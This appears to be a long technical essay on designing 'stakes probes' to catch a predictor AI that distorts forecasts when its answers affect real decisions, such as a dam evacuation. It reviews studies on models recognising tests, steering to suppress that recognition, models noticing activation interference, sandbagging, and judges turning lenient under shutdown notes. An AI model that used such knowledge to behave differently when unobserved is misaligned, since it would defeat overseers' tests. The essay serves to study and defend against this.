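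Answers to uncheckable questions can also conflict with answers to checkable ones. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of a cavity at 20%, the chance of failure with a cavity at 40%, and the chance of failure without one at 5%. These imply a 12% chance of failure (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12). To report 8% consistently, the predictor could lower the chance of a cavity to about 9%, which we could check by drilling at many dams. Or it could lower the chance of failure with a cavity to 20%, which we could check against the record of other damaged dams. Bengio and colleagues want training to penalise such inconsistencies, including those among statements whose truth nobody can observe directly. That would make it harder to distort one estimate alone, but a predictor could still remain consistent by shifting a whole set of related estimates together.

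The stakes probe still works for questions about the reservoir that the operator lowered and about the inspector's private beliefs. It will detect a predictor that skews uncheckable answers only when the stakes are high, provided that the predictor believes both statements about the stakes, but not one that skews every uncheckable answer regardless of the stakes.

### The safety query in the Scientist AI design

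To compare the risk of harm with and without a release, the Scientist AI guardrail has to ask the predictor two questions. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, slightly simplified, it computes

logit Q(H | c, do(deployed answer = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(deployed answer = noprediction)),

where H is the designated harm, c is the context, q is the number that the system would release, and logit stands for the log-odds. A negative result counts as zero.

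If H is deaths in a disorderly evacuation, the first question is how likely those deaths are if the system releases a 12% forecast. The format shows that someone is considering a release. A tester who sends only plain questions about spillways will never produce this cue, and a predictor could distort its answers only when a query contains it.

A query's format is limited evidence that it is a test. The guardrail always includes questions about both release and withholding, so neither question shows what the system will do. The check applies to every query, so the format doesn't distinguish an evacuation from a training exercise. Ordinary code builds these queries, and a tester can use the same code to build test queries.

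Queries in this format are also common in training, where no release follows. Bengio and colleagues require that safety queries of this form make up at least a minimum share of the training distribution, written π(Q_safe) ≥ τ_s, where Q_safe is the set of such queries. The requirement is meant to make the predictor accurate about harm, but it also makes the format weaker evidence that a query comes from real use. If training uses a billion queries and the minimum is 1%, at least ten million of them are safety queries. If the deployed system makes a million safety checks in its lifetime, with two queries in each, a query in this format is at least five times as likely to come from training as from real use.

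How much this helps depends on details the requirement leaves open. It calls for a "non-negligible" weight but gives no figure. It covers the form of the query but doesn't guarantee that the contents of c will look alike, and a training query written before deployment can't contain a genuine history of deployment queries. The designers could generate histories, but those might contain the artificial details that Singh and Chaudhary found models using as cues. If the tester copies the format, I think it is a minor cue, and the context inside it is a more serious one.

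Checkability is a bigger problem for these queries than their format. The system either releases the forecast or withholds it, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same evacuation. Suppose the honest estimates of H are 1.3% with release and 0.5% without. The log-odds rise by just under 1, so a system with a threshold of 1 releases the forecast. If the predictor instead reports 2% for release, the rise is about 1.4, and the district gets "noprediction". No one will then see what would have happened after a release, which is the evidence that could expose the distortion. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option. Withholding a forecast from a town below a weak spillway is risky, and they say such cases need a separate analysis.

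The predictor's training objective offers some protection, because it compares predictions with the Bayesian posterior rather than with later events. In principle, it penalises an error about an evacuation that never happened as much as any other error, though in practice the strength of that penalty depends on how well training approximates the posterior.

The table sets out which cues a tester can remove and what removing them does to the probe.

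| Cue | What it reveals | Can the tester remove it? | Cost to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit stakes sentence | Somebody wants the predictor to notice the stakes | Only by making such sentences normal in real queries | Real stakes sentences carry evidence about the dam, so honest answers may differ |
| Researcher's or language model's style | Who wrote the query | Mostly, by using real documents | The tester needs access to real files |
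| Grave consequences | A situation that is rare in ordinary use | Only if real use is equally grave | Milder stakes give less reason to distort |
| Close calls | Somebody selected the case | Yes, by including ordinary cases | Many more queries for each useful pair |
| Missing or mismatched records | Somebody invented or altered the file | Mostly, by copying complete records | Little freedom to change the evidence |
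| History of earlier queries | A matching arm, or a history wiped clean | Yes, with a separate history for each arm | Extra work, and invented histories may look artificial |
| Old dates | The outcome is already known | Yes, by asking about open questions | None for a stakes probe; a long wait for a test scored on outcomes |
| Checkability | Whether anyone could expose a distortion | Only in part, through hidden surveys and consistency checks | Surveys are expensive, and some truths stay out of reach |
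| Safety-query format | The system is considering a release | Yes, by using the guardrail's own code | Little, but the context still needs disguising |

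## How well do current models recognise tests, and can that recognition be suppressed?

When asked how likely a transcript is to come from a test, the best current models rate a random test transcript above a random real one about nine times in ten. Researchers can weaken this recognition by altering a model's internal activity, but much of it remained in published attempts. The studies looked at general language models, mostly in chats or working as agents on tasks such as coding. None measured a predictor built only to return probabilities, so applying their results to the dam probe takes some extrapolation. Such a predictor might find tests harder to recognise, because a query about a spillway is shorter than a coding session and holds fewer cues, or easier, because it would have had far more practice at estimating probabilities from context.

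### Asking the models

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of test recognition in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

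In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues updated the method for newer models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. Each judge answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody would use the output or only score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. They chose each judge's questions separately because a question that works well for one model can work badly for another. For each judge, they tried every set of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best. Using the same set for every judge instead lowered the AUROC of some models by up to 0.08.

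The newest model had the highest AUROC in every closed-source family. Scores rose from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6) at Anthropic, from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.87 at Google, and from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The Anthropic comparison does not separate age from size, since Haiku is the company's small model and Opus a large one.

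Part of each score may come from the choice of transcripts. Chats made up about 76% of the test transcripts and 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agent sessions. A detector that called every chat a test and every agent session real would therefore score about 0.60 without recognising anything about testing.

The model that wrote a transcript also affects the result, and accounts for the 11.25% of variance mentioned earlier. Although every conversation in that comparison was real, those written by Claude Opus 4.5 received an average test score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Tests are therefore easier to pick out in a benchmark that takes most of its real transcripts from Claude than in one that takes them from Gemini. The mixture can change which judge ranks first, even though the judges' ability is the same. Li and colleagues recommend using real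 transcripts from the judge's own model family, or a statistical correction where there are too few. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected.

The wording of the question also affects how often a model appears to recognise a test. When asked about the motive behind one set of coding tasks and one set of office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance. When asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it pointed to a test more than 89% of the time. A goal-directed predictor needs to know whether anyone will act on its answer, which is slightly different from both motive and origin. The closest of the 20 questions is whether a subtly incorrect answer would be likely to affect anyone badly in the real world.

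Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on recognition, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Asking may itself make a model suspicious, but if that raises all its estimates equally, AUROC doesn't change, since it depends only on their order. The bound also assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. This gap is serious for a stakes probe, because a predictor that distorts forecasts about dams may also distort its stated probability that a query is a test.

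### The setting and the task

If a model recognises a simulated test, the tester needs to know whether to repair the simulation or change the task. In a case study at the UK's AI Security Institute, Souly and colleagues used three sets of transcripts to separate cues in the setting from cues in the task. The first set came from real coding sessions by the institute's staff. For the second, they had a language model summarise the task in each session, then ran the summarised tasks in their simulation. The tasks are the same in both sets, so comparing them isolates the effect of the setting. The third set came from sabotage scenarios run in the same simulation, which changes the task.

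Each model saw one real and one simulated transcript and had to say which was the test. On ordinary tasks, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 62%, and most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. All of them did better when the simulated transcript was a sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each model judged simulated sessions that it had produced itself. Differences in style could therefore have made the simulated transcripts easier to identify, which makes the near-chance results on ordinary tasks stronger evidence that the simulated sessions were hard to recognise.

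A dam authority could copy this design by comparing real queries with simulated queries about routine maintenance, and then with simulated queries about evacuations. If the predictor can't tell real maintenance queries from simulated ones but still recognises the simulated evacuation queries, making the simulated paperwork more realistic won't hide the test.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

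Many developers measure recognition by searching a model's reasoning and answers for remarks that it may be in a test. These remarks can become rarer even as models get better at recognising tests. Souly and colleagues found that the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the preview was 2 to 3 percentage points better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests in some settings.

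The gap between recognising tests when asked and mentioning them unprompted widened in the next release, Claude Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's figures from the model's system card, the report Anthropic published with it. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It raised the possibility of a test unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

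Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, the company's open-weight model, mentioned being tested about as often in most of Reflection's safety tests as on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The exception was a set of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, where it sometimes pointed out the trick. Reflection adds that the absence of such remarks isn't evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

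Testers can also unintentionally select for conversations in which the model doesn't voice suspicion. In the UK institute's simulation, the AI tester could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, and it often did so when the model voiced suspicion. Souly and colleagues warn that this may favour conversations in which the model is suspicious but the tester doesn't notice, although they expect the effect to be small for now. Reflection similarly excluded from its audits of dangerous behaviour the runs in which its judge rated the model as aware of the test. If a predictor returns only a number, testers would have no remarks to search for signs of suspicion.

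The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers. In Reflection's test of DNA-fragment design, a model called Inkling 1T searched its workspace for files about the evaluation, while GLM-5.2 hardly mentioned grading, yet both solved every attempt. A high AUROC therefore shows that a model could treat tests differently, but finding out whether it does requires comparing its behaviour under different conditions.

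### Reading recognition from inside the network

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. If the difference between tests and real use corresponds to a consistent direction in the activations, a tester can detect that difference without asking the model anything. Researchers call the tool for this a linear probe, but calling it a "linear classifier" avoids confusion with a stakes probe.

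Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for each of six open models with a method from earlier work:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts from that earlier work. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
2. They recorded the activations a(x) at the last token of each prompt x, layer by layer.
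3. They subtracted the evaluator activations from the real-user activations in each pair and averaged the 16 differences to get a direction v.
4. They scored any new prompt by how far its activations point along that direction:

score(x) = a(x) · v / |v|.

A high score means the prompt looks like real use. Heidari and colleagues then tried to separate WildChat prompts from the questions in MASK, a test of honesty. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model but was below 0.5 at some layers, particularly in the Olmo models, so the choice of layer matters a great deal. WildChat and MASK also differ in subject and format, and a classifier could partly use those differences to separate them.

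The Olmo developers publish versions of their models from several stages of training, which allowed Heidari and colleagues to see when the distinction appears. It was present after the first stage, in which the model learns only to continue text, and became clearer after fine-tuning on example answers. A predictor trained from scratch could therefore acquire it without being trained as a chat assistant.

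Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained 480 classifiers on Llama-3.3-70B, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. The best layer for each dataset gave an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same benchmark that was used to pick the layers. But a classifier that scored 0.82 clearly beat a random direction (0.52), prompt length (0.58) and a count of special characters (0.60). It also labelled nearly all the prompts in two published tests of deception as test-like.

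These classifiers detect a difference between tests and real conversations, but it is much less certain that they detect the model's own recognition of a particular test. Heidari and colleagues compared the classifier's score for each prompt with how clearly the model said that it was in a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction. Models seldom say such things, which limits what the comparison can show.

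To solve this problem, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed most explicit talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning. The § then served as a label, for each prompt, of whether the model had recognised a test. The researchers tried to predict the § from activations recorded before it appeared, using three kinds of tool. Across four benchmarks, the best of ten linear classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.66. The best version of a tool that translates activations into likely words had a median of 0.72, and the best version of a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations had a median of 0.63. On one of the four benchmarks, none of them did clearly better than chance.

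The § symbol is an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts that looked like exam questions, but not on those where the original model had been suspicious of the user's intentions. A dam probe looks little like an exam, so we can't infer from poor detection of § how well such tools would work on it.

### Steering towards real use

The same direction can be used to change what a model does. During processing, the tester adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

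a′(x) = a(x) + α × m × v / |v|.

Here m is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards real use, and a negative α pushes it towards a test.

Heidari and colleagues showed that steering models towards treating a prompt as a test made them talk more about being tested. Scores for such talk, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points depending on the model. Steering towards real use, which a stakes probe needs, did not consistently lower the scores. We can conclude little from this about whether suppression is possible, because the unsteered models scored almost zero and had little room to fall.

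The model that writes § had plenty of room. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the symbol in four conditions.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told that it is deployed | Told that this is not an evaluation | Steered towards real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
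| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Steering nearly eliminated the § symbol where it was already rare, but had much less effect where the test cues were obvious. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation removed the symbol almost completely, but this may have stopped the model from applying its learned rule for writing § without changing what it recognised. Ordinary models often continue to suspect a test after being told that a request is genuine (see the earlier discussion of wording).

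Nguyen and colleagues tried to use steering to recover hidden ability. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their linear directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, recovered up to 25% of it. Adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. This wasn't quite a test of suppressed recognition, though, because the model had been told to underperform and so had a reason to do so whether or not it recognised a test.

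The closest precedent for a stakes probe is Hua and colleagues' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026). According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua's team trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. Steering the model towards deployment made it add them less often. In this case, suppressing the model's recognition of a test changed a behaviour that depended on it. But the model had learned to treat any mention of one fictional company as a sign of an evaluation, and cues in an ordinary query would be less clear.

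### A stakes probe with recognition suppressed

For the dam, the tester would first find the direction using pairs of queries unrelated to spillways, then run the exercise and evacuation arms twice, once normally and once steered towards real use. The table shows several possible results, assuming that the honest posterior is 12%, that a coin toss chose the stakes statements, and that a predictor with goals wants to prevent an evacuation.

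| Predictor | Exercise, normal | Evacuation, normal | Exercise, steered | Evacuation, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and unaffected by steering | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Had recognised the probe; believes the exercise statement | 12% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Had recognised the probe; now expects action on every answer | 12% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Honest, but steering damages its forecasts | 12% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
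| Honest, but now takes both statements for ordinary requests | 12% | 12% | 6% | 29% |

Comparing the two steered arms would catch only the predictor in the second row. Steering could override the exercise statement and lower both answers, so the tester must also compare each steered answer with its normal counterpart. That comparison can't separate the third row from the fourth, but repeating it for a dam with nobody living below it can. If steering damages the forecast, the answer should shift there too, whereas a predictor that lowers its answer to prevent an evacuation would have no reason to do so.

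In the last row, an honest predictor shows a gap because steering has stopped it from taking the coin toss into account. It treats the evacuation as a sign that engineers are worried, as in the earlier example where honest answers were 6% and 29%. The tester can prevent this by using stakes that give no evidence about the outcome, even in real use. The district could, for example, review its evacuation plans for all dams on a fixed schedule, regardless of their condition.

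Steering can expose a goal that removing cues would miss. In the earlier example, a predictor without cues put the odds that a query was real at 9 to 1. It answered honestly, because distorting its answers served its goal only when the odds were above 99 to 1. A perfectly disguised test would leave the odds at 9 to 1 and the goal undetected. Steering that raised the odds more than elevenfold would make it distort its answers.

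### Incomplete suppression and damaged forecasts

If the answers stay at 12%, the predictor may be honest, or the steering may have missed part of what it uses to recognise tests. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions, each of which makes a model write code. Recognition of tests could similarly be spread across many directions.

The tester can't check for this just by using the steered direction as a detector. In the experiments of Donnelly and colleagues, the direction that steered best was a poor detector. It did no better than chance on three of the four detection benchmarks, and its high score on the fourth seems to reflect a quirk of that benchmark's prompts. A better check is to train a copy of the predictor to lower its forecasts whenever a query looks real, then see whether steering exposes the distortion. If it doesn't, it means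 very little that the original's forecast stays at 12% under steering. Success on the copy would be encouraging, although a distortion trained in on purpose may be easier to expose than one that arose by itself.

Steering can also have effects unrelated to recognition. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses when steered at high strengths. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22% of the lost accuracy, nearly as much as the best relevant feature. A tester who hadn't tried unrelated directions could have mistaken such a gain for evidence about evaluations. The dam probe should therefore include steering of the same size in several random or unrelated directions.

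Donnelly and colleagues chose a steering strength that didn't noticeably lower benchmark performance, but forecasts need a finer check because steering could move one from 12% to 8% without changing most benchmark scores. If steering adds random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to each answer, the tester needs about 25 dams to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap between the arms at the 5% significance level. Adding more dams won't remove a consistent bias, so the tester also has to measure how steering changes answers to questions where the predictor has nothing to gain.

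### Noticing the interference

A predictor might also detect changes to its activations. If its activations are changed only in tests, rewriting the query cannot remove this cue. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, a LawZero study, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them, either by setting some to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the affected sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

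Fornasiere and colleagues then showed the models a single sentence and asked whether a disturbance had been applied. When there was none, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise that still left the models able to answer simple questions, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time. To check that noise doesn't just make models say yes, the researchers also asked unrelated questions, such as whether an English sentence was in French, and the models mostly still answered correctly. The Olmo model rarely reported a disturbance when shown a single sentence, but it could accurately identify which of two sentences had been disturbed, so a model's denial isn't good evidence that it detected nothing. Olmo could already locate disturbances better than chance after its first stage of training, which again suggests that a predictor trained from scratch might learn to do so.

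Random noise differs from steering, which pushes a model in a meaningful direction. Fornasiere and colleagues cite studies in which models also report steering, but researchers dispute those results because steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept anyway. The experiments also show only that models can report interference when asked, not that they would notice it while forecasting and change their answers.

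If a predictor treated signs of steering as evidence of a test, the effect could be large. If a model reports a disturbance 95.9% of the time when it is present and 12.6% of the time when it is absent, the likelihood ratio is about 7.6. If a predictor began at odds of 9 to 1 that a query was real, noticing interference used only in tests would lower those odds to about 1.2 to 1. Steering would then have to counteract the evidence of testing that it had introduced.

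Weaker steering may escape notice, since each model in the LawZero study had a strength below which it detected steering no better than by guessing. Testers would have to measure whether any strength is both too weak for their predictor to notice and strong enough to suppress recognition. The district could also disturb the activations by the same amount in random directions during real forecasts, so that interference no longer indicated a test. This would make the forecasts it uses to decide on evacuations somewhat less accurate.

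## Do stated stakes change the judgements of current models?

Current models change their judgements when a prompt mentions consequences, by a few percentage points in some experiments and about twenty in others. But sentences unrelated to consequences also change their judgements. The published experiment closest to a stakes probe didn't include such sentences for comparison, so it can't show why the judgements changed.

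### An experiment on AI judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. *Context Over Content* tests whether a judge's verdict depends on what will happen to the model it is rating. The study used a fixed set of 1,520 answers to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general one, MT-Bench. The set was split equally among sound answers, subtly harmful or flawed answers, refusals, and blatantly harmful answers. Three open-weight judges labelled each answer safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a query), giving 18,240 verdicts.

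The baseline prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other three prompts added a short note about the evaluation and its consequences. In one, low scores would lead to retraining, and in another, to permanent shutdown. In the third, high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The table gives the percentage of subtly harmful answers that each judge labelled unsafe.

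| Judge and benchmark | Baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

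On HarmBench, every judge became more lenient under every note. The largest drop was 9.8 points, or about 15 of 150 answers. The effect was weaker on WildGuard, where Qwen never became more lenient and DeepSeek-R1 became stricter under the deployment note that had produced its largest drop on HarmBench.

The paper's summary reports an average shift of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency on the two safety benchmarks, across all four kinds of answer, depending on the judge and the note. Its detailed results imply smaller averages, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons in those results, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't move. Chance would rarely produce such an imbalance if the comparisons were independent, but all three notes share a single baseline run. DeepSeek-R1 sampled its answers randomly, so an unusually strict baseline run could have made every note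 appear to cause leniency.

### Silence about the stakes

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers searched 4,560 of these texts for words connected with the notes and found none. This is a little surprising, because the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which would probably turn up now and then in any discussion of harmful answers. Planting a few mentions in the texts would be a good way to check that the search works.

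Even if the count is right, silence about the stakes isn't a sign of concealment, because judges also fail to mention influences they have no apparent reason to hide. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two answers and attached irrelevant labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. Swapping the dates on pairs of factual answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. With pairs of stories, the same swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the dates.

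A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's stated ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, though swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points. A model's explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether stakes affected its answer.

### Belief, imitation or wording

The judges in *Context Over Content* may have believed the note and favoured an outcome, such as keeping the rated model in service. They may have imitated people, who often mark leniently when a bad mark would hurt somebody. Or they may have reacted to the wording. The notes all had a heading in capitals and words like "safety" and "evaluation", none of which appeared in the baseline prompt. The notes also didn't make entirely clear whether the model at risk was the one being rated or the judge.

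There is some support for the idea that AI judges are lenient because they imitate people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay marking, found that AI judges differ widely in severity, as untrained human markers do. But this shared fault doesn't show that the leniency also comes from imitation.

A safe-or-unsafe verdict, like a recommendation to evacuate, can't show whether the stakes changed the estimate of harm or only the threshold for calling something unsafe. The verdict can also stay the same when the estimate changes. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a study of bias in models that handle images and text, changes such as relabelling the options moved the probability of the original answer by about 3 to 9 points on average in one group of models, and this could happen without changing the answer.

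A follow-up experiment could separate the three explanations by changing what the note says. The table shows how each kind of judge should respond.

| Note | Believes the note and favours the rated model | Imitates lenient human markers | Reacts to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to shutdown | More lenient | More lenient | More lenient |
| High scores lead to shutdown | Stricter | Stricter | More lenient |
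| Low scores lead to shutdown, but nobody will record this verdict | No change | Little change | More lenient |
| Low scores cost a human author their job | No change | More lenient | Depends on the words |
| Low scores go in a different folder | No change | No change | Perhaps more lenient |

The fourth note is the most useful for telling imitation from a wish to protect AI models. The researchers could also give the same notes to human markers and compare the sizes of the shifts. But a judge that imitates protective people also protects the models it rates, so imitation and a goal may look the same in familiar situations. The difference should show in unfamiliar ones, such as when a forecast affects a shutdown only indirectly, in a way that human writing gives no example of. A judge with the goal would skew that forecast too.

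The existing results don't fit a protective goal well. Shutdown is worse for a model than retraining, but the shutdown note produced less leniency on average. On MT-Bench, every judge labelled more refusals unsafe under every note, which a judge trying to protect the model would be unlikely to do. DeepSeek-V3 went from 55% at baseline to 66% under the shutdown note. The leniency under the deployment note does fit, because a judge that favoured the rated model would give it the high scores that would get it deployed. The researchers call this leniency a paradox because they had expected strictness.

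### Stakes that change nothing

Some stated consequences have almost no effect on models' judgements. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer and nothing for declining to answer, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. Honest confidence should not depend on the penalty, and the models' stated confidence barely changed.

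But the models also kept answering nearly every question. If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is about 99% for a penalty of 100. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties, scaled by the size of the penalty, was −0.54. It would have been −0.09 if the model had answered only when its stated confidence reached that threshold. The models' confidence may therefore have stayed steady because they made little use of the penalties, and not because they kept their beliefs separate from the stakes.

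The same could happen with a dam. If a predictor returns 12% in both arms, the tester should check that it understood the stakes sentence. One way is to ask, in a separate query, how likely the district is to evacuate after a forecast of 11%.

### Probabilities under bets, contracts and fees

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* comes closer to a stakes probe in one respect, because its models return probabilities. Six small models estimated the chance of events such as a loan default or a machine failure in 200 cases, first with no payoffs and then alongside a decision. The decision took eight forms, which included a bet offered by a bookmaker, a contract sold by a trading desk, and a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depended on the event.

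Across all eight forms, the probabilities moved by 16 to 24 points beyond sampling variation when the models answered directly, and by 10 to 27 points when they reasoned first, with or without a worked example. These shifts are far larger than the four-point distortion in the dam example.

Not all of this movement is a fault. A bookmaker who offers to pay 1,000 against a stake of 100 implies that the event has roughly a 9% chance, so an honest forecaster might reasonably take the odds into account. The decision prompts were also longer and asked for a choice as well as a number. The measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether the models leaned towards a particular outcome.

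The researchers then fine-tuned each model to repeat the probability it had given without payoffs and to choose the action that followed from it. For models trained to answer directly, the movement fell to between 2 and 12 points. New forms of decision added at most 2 points, but new subjects doubled or tripled the movement. A predictor that has learned to ignore payoffs in questions about loans might therefore still react to them in questions about dams. Such training also makes stakes probes less informative, since a predictor may learn to hold its answer steady only when a query resembles the training examples.

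### Irrelevant sentences and one-sided questions

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) studied whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. It treated the probabilities as betting prices and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a predictor gives a spillway a 5% chance of first failing in the next six months, a 5% chance in the six months after that, and a 13% chance over the whole year. The full-year chance should be 10%, the sum of the other two. Someone who bets on each half-year and against the full year, with a payout of 100 on each bet, gains 3 whatever happens, or 1 for every 100 at stake across the three bets.

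The guaranteed profit on forecasts of stock returns ranged from about 0.2 per 100 for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. When Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, some of the notes raised the profit about tenfold. A note that the person asking had 10% of their savings in the company, which is a kind of stakes statement, made the forecasts significantly less coherent, but so did a note that the person had drunk coffee that morning. A researcher who had tried only the savings note could easily have concluded that the model was reacting to the stakes.

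A consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism isn't evidence of a goal either. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that something, such as a start-up, would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. Every model leaned one way, by 4 to 17 points. Fourteen leaned towards success, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards failure. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made all five Qwen models less optimistic and all four Llama models more optimistic. The effect is consistent within each family, but it hardly shows that the Llama models want the things they are asked about to succeed.

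The lean disappeared when the prompt stated the relevant base rate, because the models repeated it. If a dam file mentions a 12% failure rate for similar spillways, a predictor could therefore answer 12% in both arms of the test, even if it would distort an estimate it had to make itself.

### Control arms

The gap between two arms has to exceed what ordinary noise would produce. Part of that noise is sampling variation, which *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* estimates by repeating identical prompts. If σ₁ is the spread of a single answer given with payoffs, and σ₀ is the spread of a single answer given without them, then comparing one answer with the average of five gives an expected absolute gap of

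√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₀²/5),

even when the payoffs have no effect. With a spread of 5 points in both cases, the expected gap is about 4.4 points.

However, repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the effect of its wording, so the tester has to vary the wording. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, but a note about coffee still changed its forecasts. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) presents the same record of coin tosses in four ways and uses the resulting differences as its noise floor.

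In the dam example, the evacuation sentence needs controls of about the same length and form. They should also include the figure 10%, because its mere presence may pull an honest estimate of 12% downwards. One control could say that the district will print its report in colour if the probability is 10% or more. Another could say that the district will evacuate the town if a separate survey puts the probability at 10% or more. The second control still mentions evacuation, but the predictor's answer no longer affects whether it happens. The table shows how a tester might interpret the results, using invented averages over many dams.

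| Sentence added to the query | Average answer | Likely reason for the further drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | |
| The answer decides whether to print in colour | 10.7% | An extra sentence and the figure 10% |
| A separate survey decides whether to evacuate | 10.2% | The grave subject |
| The answer decides whether to evacuate | 8.0% | The answer's influence |

The controls account for all but 2.2 points of the drop, which would otherwise look like a four-point reaction to stakes. They should also use the same framing as the evacuation sentence, whether gains or losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that switching between the two framings, with the probabilities unchanged, changed the category of the model's recommendation in over a third of comparisons.

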